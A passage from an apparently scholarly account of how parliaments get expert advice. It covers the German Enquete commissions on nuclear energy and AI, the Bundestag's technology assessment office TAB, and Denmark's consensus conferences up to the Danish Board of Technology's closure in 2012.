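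The paths also showed when breeders would matter. The commission assumed that West Germany could buy at most 500,000 tonnes of natural uranium by 2030, and thought 250,000 a more sensible target. Path 1 would use 650,000 tonnes with ordinary reactors alone, and 390,000 with breeders. Path 2 would use 425,000 tonnes without breeders, which was under the maximum but well over the target. On Paths 3 and 4, the country would have no use for breeders. The argument over breeders therefore depended partly on economic growth and insulation, which members of parliament were better able to judge than reactor design.

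The members then published their own assessments of the paths, which fill nearly fifty pages. Birkhofer and Helmut Schaefer, an energy engineer from Munich, criticized the high savings in Paths 3 and 4. They said that owners could hardly bring old buildings up to the necessary standard, and that the forced ventilation in airtight new homes would become a straitjacket. They also distrusted fifty-year forecasts. A forecaster in 1929 had expected Germany to have two million motor vehicles by 1980, but West Germany alone now had more than 26 million.

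Their warning about forecasts was sound, but it applied more to Path 1 than to the paths they disliked. West Germany used about as much energy in 1990 as in 1978, although its economy had grown considerably. It had also more than doubled its nuclear capacity by then, so opponents of nuclear power had not been proved right either.

### Twelve votes to three

Twelve of the fifteen members signed joint conclusions, which recommended keeping both a long-term nuclear future and a non-nuclear one possible and putting off the choice until about 1990. The country would build ordinary reactors as demand required, save as much energy as it could, promote renewable sources, and develop both reprocessing and direct burial of spent fuel. The signatories included Altner and von Ehrenstein, although the text allowed new nuclear plants, and Häfele, although it also allowed for giving up nuclear power altogether.

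The three Christian Democratic (CDU/CSU) members dissented. They thought keeping the nuclear option open was not enough, and wanted about two new plants a year until 1990. The commission printed their text directly after the majority's, where its readers were likely to see it.

In a footnote to the dissent, Birkhofer, Knizia and Schaefer declared that they could agree with the Christian Democrats' text, but had abstained on it and backed the majority's because that made a broad political consensus possible. If they had voted for the Christian Democrats' text instead, the result might have been nine to six. Häfele joined them in a similar footnote on nuclear waste, where the result would have been eight to seven if all four had done the same. At the US National Academies, members who sign an agreed text for the sake of unity usually leave no record of what they gave up.

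After ten weeks, Lenzer, Pfeifer and colleagues (1980) complained in a formal written question, *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung zum Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“*, that the government had taken no position on the report. All three dissenting members of parliament signed it. The economics and research ministries replied two weeks later. An opposition parliamentary group can force the government to answer with such a question, but an expert without a group's backing cannot.

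### Two teams on one reactor

The commission did not settle whether the Kalkar reactor was safe enough. Its members disagreed most about the Bethe-Tait accident, in which the reactor produces more heat than its coolant can remove, two independent shutdown systems both fail, and a power surge destroys the core. Scientists working on the reactor's licence had recently calculated that the surge would release less than 100 megajoules of mechanical energy, and the licensing rules required the reactor vessel to withstand 370. The sceptics pointed to published calculations above 370 and asked how anyone could prove an upper limit. All the members accepted that strict proof was impossible.

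They therefore recommended two further studies, one to re-examine the upper limit and one to compare the risk from Kalkar with that from Biblis B, a large modern conventional reactor. Scientists for and against breeders were to take part in both. The Christian Democrats also wanted a risk study, but their list left out the comparison with a conventional reactor, the part a lay member would have found easiest to use.

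In May 1981 the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats appointed a second commission, with seven members of parliament and nine experts (Bundestag). By then the risk study had become a contest between GRS, West Germany's reactor safety organisation, which did the official analysis, and critics led by the physicist Jochen Benecke, who did their own. GRS found that Kalkar would be no more dangerous than Biblis B. The critics disputed both the calculations and the conclusion. Birkhofer, who had helped to recommend the study, was a managing director of GRS, so the critics had good reason to want their own team.

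The second commission had to report on the Kalkar reactor by 23 September 1982, six days after the governing coalition collapsed. Its report, *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), contains a majority recommendation to let the reactor start and a minority recommendation against it. On 3 December, after the Free Democrats had formed a new coalition with the Christian Democrats, the Bundestag voted to allow the start. It published the recommendations, the debates and its decision in *Der "Schnelle Brüter" in Kalkar* (1983). GRS's summary of its work, *Risikoorientierte Analyse zum SNR-300* (1984), came out sixteen months after the vote.

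The reactor was completed but never went into operation, as the Karlsruhe engineer Marth recorded in *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* (1994). The Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where Kalkar lies, was responsible for licensing it and withheld the final licences. The federal government ordered the state to continue the licensing procedure, and the Constitutional Court upheld the order in 1990. In 1991 the Dutch government, a partner in the project, told its parliament that Germany no longer expected to get the missing licences (Tweede Kamer, *Notitie over het SNR 300 project (Kalkar)*, 1991). The German federal government abandoned the project that March.

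The critics contributed little to this outcome. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned many Germans, and the Social Democrats as a party, against nuclear power, and cheap uranium had removed much of the economic case for breeders. The critics' study gave the Bundestag minority a technical argument to put in the official record, but it persuaded few of the members who voted in 1982.

The four paths had worked better than the rival safety studies because both sides ran their assumptions through one model, so a reader could trace each difference in the results to an assumption about growth or insulation. The safety studies came from separate teams using separate methods, and a member of parliament had to decide which physicists to trust, as senators had in 1969 when Rathjens and Wohlstetter disagreed about missile silos. The commission could have asked the two teams to list together the assumptions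 that accounted for their different answers.

### The commission on artificial intelligence

The Bundestag set up its Enquete commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The commission divided its work among six groups, covering the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. It handed over its report on 28 October 2020. *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a press release from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), described the process as two years of debate, analysis and some argument. The report ran to about 800 pages and contained 71 dissenting opinions, to which members wrote only six replies.

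The economy group wanted public money to support start-ups, ambitious long-term projects and shared stores of data from which companies could develop AI. In a footnote to the group's interim summary (Bundestag, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“*, 2019), a minority objected that AI does not deserve funding for its own sake and that the state should fund only the development and use of AI that serves the common good.

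Under the majority's approach, a company could win a grant because its technology was promising. The minority's rule would have changed which projects got money by also requiring companies to show a public benefit. Officials would have had to decide what counted as one, which is hard for basic research, whose uses nobody can foresee, but fairly easy for a product close to sale. The groups could have agreed on a rule for such products. The footnote omits this argument and the objectors' names, so it is a much weaker record than the signed statements of 1980. The dispute was also about policy rather than what AI can do, so expert knowledge alone could not resolve it.

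The Greens worried that the recommendations would come too late. In March 2020, seven months before the final report, they asked the government what it had done with those already agreed. In their question, reprinted in the government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, they argued that a commission has an effect only if the government takes up its proposals.

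It is hard to find a decision that the commission clearly caused. Five weeks after the report, the government revised its AI strategy and raised planned spending by 2025 from three billion to five billion euros, but it had already promised the extra money in a stimulus package that June. A 2021 law is a slightly better candidate. It entitles works councils, which represent employees inside companies, to call in an outside expert when they have to assess an AI system. The commission's group on work had argued in its interim summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (Bundestag, 2020), that AI changes too fast for detailed legislation, and that lawmakers should help the people who set workplace rules to act for themselves. Trade unions had already wanted stronger rights for works councils, so the commission may only have added support. The main rules on AI in Germany now come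 from the European Union's AI Act.

### Party voices and unread pages

Critics of Enquete commissions say that experts become spokesmen for the parties that nominate them. The 1980 votes do not simply confirm this, because three experts, Birkhofer, Knizia and Schaefer, agreed with the Christian Democrats' text but voted for the other side's. The votes do show that experts on a commission behave somewhat like politicians. The three gave up a position they believed in to reach a compromise, which is normal for a member of parliament but makes the vote a poor guide to what specialists think.

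The second commission fits the criticism better. It had to give a yes or no on one reactor while a coalition was collapsing, and its members split. Experts can probably depart from their party's line more easily when a commission is working out choices for the future than when a vote is weeks away.

Equal voting rights can also make a commission with as many experts as politicians look like an impartial scientific panel, although the parties chose the experts. A member who wants to know how many specialists hold a view would learn more from a survey of the field than from counting dissents. The commissions could also ask each expert to state in the report which group nominated them.

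The second complaint is that nobody reads such long reports. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, welcomed the AI report as a "Mammutwerk" (mammoth work) and a work of reference (Bitkom (2020)), which does not suggest that many people would read it through. Reading it at two minutes a page would take about 27 hours. The commission did publish short summaries of each group's results, but the economy group's interim summary gave the minority only a footnote, so a busy reader would hardly notice the disagreement.

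The nuclear report was shorter, at under 200 pages, and other people used its results. Researchers at the Jülich nuclear research centre asked interest groups what they valued in an energy system, turned the answers into measurable criteria, and had experts and randomly chosen citizens judge the report's four paths by those criteria (Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues, in *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*). The paths were easy to reuse because they fitted into one table. No single result of the AI commission seems to have been taken up as widely. Its seventy-one dissents were also too many for members to debate, and only six received replies, which is too few. A commission could limit each member to a few dissents and require the majority to answer every one.

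### TAB, the permanent office

When an Enquete commission finishes its work, it dissolves, and the Bundestag loses its staff and knowledge. The Bundestag also has a permanent adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, the Bundestag invited bids and signed a three-year trial contract on 29 August 1990. In March 1993 it decided to make the service permanent.

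The winner was the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre. Its systems analysts ran the office separately from its reactor engineers, who had done much of the early work on the Kalkar breeder and so might not have seemed impartial. The centre later became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which still runs TAB and appoints its director in consultation with the responsible Bundestag committee (EPTA).

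Because TAB's staff work for a research institute, neither a new parliamentary majority nor the Bundestag's own administration can simply replace them. The US Congress could close the OTA by leaving it out of one spending bill. The Bundestag could also stop funding TAB, but the institute would survive and its scientists would keep their other work. The drawback is that TAB's researchers have to learn what members need through a committee, whereas the staff of Britain's POST work inside Parliament.

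Any parliamentary group or committee can propose a subject. One rapporteur from each group then discusses the proposals with TAB, which advises on feasibility, and the rapporteurs try to agree on a list for the research committee (EPTA). A party that dislikes a subject can hold it up at this stage. In the committee, a proposal needs the support of only a third of the members (EPTA), so the opposition has a better chance than it had with the OTA. An outside expert with a warning still has to persuade a politician to propose the subject.

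TAB reports disagreement much as the OTA did. Its staff commission papers from outside specialists, compare them and write a report setting out the evidence, the disputed points and the Bundestag's options. The staff do not vote, and a specialist whose view they reject has no right to add a dissent. TAB could grant that right, as the Enquete commissions do, by printing a page from any commissioned specialist who thinks the report misrepresents the evidence.

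TAB's recent AI studies have been narrower than the commission's report. In January 2023 it published a study of how the algorithms of large online platforms affect the way people form opinions. In April it published a background paper on ChatGPT, five months after the chatbot's release. The AI commission worked on its report for more than two years and finished it two years before ChatGPT was released.

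## Denmark: citizens who choose and question the experts

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, gave citizens with no stake in the subject much of the choice of experts. In German Enquete commissions, by contrast, parties choose the experts, including those who publish dissents. The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a small panel of citizens questions experts in public and then writes a report that the whole panel can accept. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, more than 20 of these conferences took place between 1987 and 2011.

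Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the idea to a type of conference that Americans developed in 1977, at which a panel of experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes put citizens on the panel instead and called the experts as witnesses.

### A board outside the committees' control

The Folketing, the Danish parliament, created a temporary Board of Technology by a law of June 1985, against the votes of the governing parties, and made it permanent in 1995. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the Board, reprints the 1995 law. Under that law, members of parliament could not sit on the governing board. The research minister chose its chair and three other members, and bodies such as trade unions, employers, local authorities and research councils nominated the remaining seven. The governing board decided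 what to study, and it had to favour methods that involved ordinary people directly.

Anyone could suggest a subject for the Board to study. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, reports that it received 172 suggestions for 2002. Each year staff wrote a two-page report on each of the 20 most promising, and the governing board then chose six or seven. An engineer with a warning could therefore get a study started without first persuading a politician, which was impossible at the OTA and still is at the French and German offices. The drawback was that parliament usually hadn't asked for the study, so nobody there was waiting for the result.

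### From invitation to final report

A panel usually had 12 to 16 members, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method. The Board wrote to a random sample of adults and asked those interested to reply with a letter about themselves. Staff then picked people who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.

The panel spent two weekends reading briefing material, learning the basics of the subject and writing questions for the experts. *Consensus Conference*, a guide to the method by the British charity Involve, stresses that the citizens themselves define the key points of the debate. Staff drew up a list of possible experts, and the panel chose from it and could ask for others. The Open University also describes choosing the experts as the lay members' task.

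The conference lasted four days. On the first day the experts answered the panel's questions, and on the second the panel and the audience asked follow-up questions. The panel then withdrew to write, often late into the night, until every member could accept the text. On the last day it read the report aloud to the experts, the public and the press. The experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the conclusions. The Danish Board of Technology sent the report to parliament and published it. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, from a conference held in Copenhagen in September 1995, prints the experts' papers with the panel's final document, so readers can check what an expert told the panel.

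Under this procedure, citizens rather than committee chairs decide which experts speak and what questions they answer. Unlike a chair in the US Congress, a Danish panel had no bill to defend, and it had two weekends to notice if an expert was missing. The 14 citizens who considered genetically modified food in 1999 had critics and supporters answer the same questions in front of the same people. According to the expert list reposted by PeaceLink, they heard plant biologists, a government toxicologist, the Danish Consumer Council, the president of Greenpeace Denmark and an activist from the environmental group NOAH.

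Citizens may misjudge who is qualified, and a panel could create false balance by seating a campaigner beside a professor and treating their technical claims as equal. The Board reduced this risk by letting staff check the list of experts. It also gave the other experts a chance to correct errors before the report was final, which most congressional hearings do not do.

### The first conference and the biotechnology vote

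The first consensus conference, in spring 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament was then considering a biotechnology research programme worth 500 million kroner up to 1990. In the first debate, published by Folketinget (1986), Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party asked for money for sceptical biologists. He argued that most researchers are naturally taken up with the new possibilities, and that the public also needed critical views backed by research. He and others wanted the Board to manage the programme's money for public information.

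The panel did not agree on whether gene technology was desirable. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, a member of the small Left Socialist party, told parliament that the participants had agreed only on their doubts. She said they had found many unanswered questions and much confusion among the researchers and industry representatives. Her speech is in Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), the record of the final debate on 21 May.

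Parliament approved the programme that day by 103 votes to 6, with limits written by the research committee. The programme could not support experiments in the genetic manipulation of people or higher animals, except for work on the cells of higher animals.

The conference may not have led to this restriction, although admirers of the Danish model often credit it. The committee's text, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), is dated 7 May. On 21 May Olesen said the Board had "just held" its conference, so the committee may have settled the wording before the panel reported. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, explained the restriction differently. She said that members had had time to discuss the programme, and that audiences at meetings around the country were terrified by the thought of fantasy animals. The conference was probably one expression of a public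 unease that members already knew about.

Olesen, who was on the losing side, was the only speaker to mention the conference. She wanted a public debate before parliament spent anything, and she complained that the programme set aside no fixed sum for critical research. Rahbæk Møller agreed with her about the missing sum but said his side could not have got it through a parliament with a centre-right majority. The panel's doubts therefore reached the official record through a member who shared them, much as an American expert's objection reaches a committee report. The vote also gave the Board 3 million kroner in 1987 for public information and technology assessment, with 6 million planned for 1988.

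The committee gave two outside critics a better answer than most get from a legislature, printing their letters in its report, followed by comments from the education minister, Bertel Haarder. NOAH had asked the committee to reserve the money for research without immediate commercial interest. Haarder dismissed its letter as conceptually unclear but said that parts of it might deserve consideration. An engineers' society had complained that only 4 per cent of the budget would go to information and technology assessment. Haarder replied that Denmark did not have enough qualified people to do much more risk assessment.

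### What members of parliament made of it

In a debate published by Folketinget (1988), Haarder said he had expected the Board to be something like the OTA, which he had visited in Washington, and to connect parliament with the best experts in the country. He complained that it had instead become an adult education association, and that it had given 1.2 million kroner to NOAH, which in his view had no expertise in gene technology. Hilden replied that the Board had done the work parliament gave it, and that Haarder himself had helped assign it the job of informing the public about biotechnology.

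Haarder's criticism had some merit, because a lay panel cannot tell members whether a safety calculation is right, though it can tell them which risks worry informed citizens and which answers those citizens found unconvincing. An OTA report would have been more useful to a member who needed a calculation checked. The Board brought in specialists for other projects, and from 1995 it organised public hearings for parliamentary committees at one or two months' notice. Heierbacher writes that members were getting used to asking for these hearings.

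Later panels made finer distinctions than the first. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals called it "entirely unacceptable" to create new pets this way, but thought it ethical to develop a treatment for human cancer with the same methods. The Context Institute reports that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, Klüver (1998) argues that lay panels have a political credibility that a single academic can never have. Klüver was not neutral, since he worked for the Board and later ran its staff, but his point is plausible because a minister can more easily dismiss a dissenting scientist as one opinion among many than dismiss fourteen ordinary voters who have heard both sides.

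In Heierbacher's clearest example of influence, a panel firmly held that companies should never require blood tests from job applicants. She writes that Parliament discussed the subject and banned such requirements in 1992, partly because of the conference. She does not name the law or quote a member who changed position, so it is unclear how much the panel contributed.

Members of parliament were more sceptical. Heierbacher cites a European study in which 75 per cent of Danish members knew of the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 per cent of those who knew of them, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to debates, laws or other action in parliament. The figures probably come from *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998). Joss surveyed and interviewed members and concluded that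 public participation should assist parliament's own assessment, not replace it.

One of the Board's aims was to influence members through newspapers and voters, and members may underrate that influence. But it would be hard to argue that the reports regularly shaped legislation. Heierbacher adds that they often arrived years before parliament took up a subject or a few months after it had decided, and that members seldom came to meetings about them.

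### Small panels and ready-made subjects

A panel of 14 is too small to represent a country. If one Dane in ten holds a particular view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel contains nobody who holds it is 0.9^14, or about 23 per cent. The real panels were not random either, since members had to be willing to give up two weekends and four days. A larger panel would help, though its members would find it harder to write a report together. Running two panels on the same subject would show how much the conclusions depended on who took part.

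Because members must agree on a text, they may drop a sharp warning that only two or three of them share. The Board could have let those members add a signed paragraph, as German Enquete commissions do.

The organisers also decide what the panel is for. In 1998 the French assessment office OPECST ran a citizens' conference on genetically modified crops and food, and the Swiss technology assessment centre ran one on electricity and society. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the two and finds that how democratic such events are depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. For example, the 1987 Danish conference was about industry and agriculture, so the panel was not invited to weigh medical uses, for which the case is often strongest. The 1992 panel considered a medical use and accepted it. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) examines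 a 2003 conference and also finds limits to how far the method can democratise expertise. Letting a panel rewrite its subject during the first weekend would be an easy improvement.

The most serious weakness was that neither parliament nor the government had to respond to the Board, although the 1995 law required the Board to report to parliament every year. A British select committee can expect a written reply from ministers, but a Danish panel could expect only press coverage, even when it had heard the critics and agreed with them. Requiring the responsible committee to answer each of a panel's main recommendations in writing would have added little work.

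### Closed to pay for research

On 15 November 2011 the government and the other parties to its research agreement raised the state's research reserve by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. They found part of the money by ending the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year, or 3.5 per cent of the increase. The Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party, which had defended the Board in 1988, were now the government that closed it. The day after the deal, the Board (Teknologirådet in Danish) wrote to its advisory members that it would have about 4 million kroner for winding up. It had also heard rumours that the negotiators believed they were only ending its basic grant.

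Objections to the plan came quickly. Folketinget (2012) lists protests from, among others, the European network of assessment offices, the chair of the Bundestag's research committee, the president of the Catalan parliament and 114 staff at Roskilde University. *Nature* called the plan "ill-conceived". NOAH found it doubly ironic that parliament was closing a body meant to involve citizens without involving anybody.

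The Board argued against its closure in Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), which it wrote in January 2012 despite the date. It said its grant was no higher than in 1995, before adjusting for inflation, mainly because of a large cut in 2001. It also argued that closing it would lose Denmark income as well as save money, because it had signed European Union research contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011. It had asked the government in 2010 and 2011 for an international evaluation, and proposed holding one before parliament decided. The income argument was weaker, because a successor could also win European contracts. The request for an evaluation was reasonable, but parliament closed the Board without one.

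Morten Østergaard, the research minister, told the committee that the closure was a necessary change of priorities and not a criticism of the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012)). His account is believable, since nobody had produced a critical review to justify the closure. Like the OTA in 1995, the Board was small enough for budget negotiators to cut entirely.

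The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its technology assessment institute at the end of 2012. Members of parliament had held half the seats on that institute's board, whereas Danish law kept them off the Board. Under both arrangements, the office had too few defenders when parliament looked for savings.

In June 2012 the Danish Board became a non-profit foundation funded by the projects it can sell. A draft of the committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), praised the old Board's independence and originality. Haarder, who had criticised the Board in 1988, was a member of the committee. The draft welcomed future cooperation with the foundation, as long as parliament did not have to commit particular resources to it. Østergaard refused to give the foundation special status and said it would have to compete for work on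 the same terms as everybody else.

The Board had asked parliament to consider above all whether the Board could still start its own projects. Its public grant allowed it to convene a panel on a subject that ministers and companies would rather avoid, but the foundation first has to find someone willing to pay for one.
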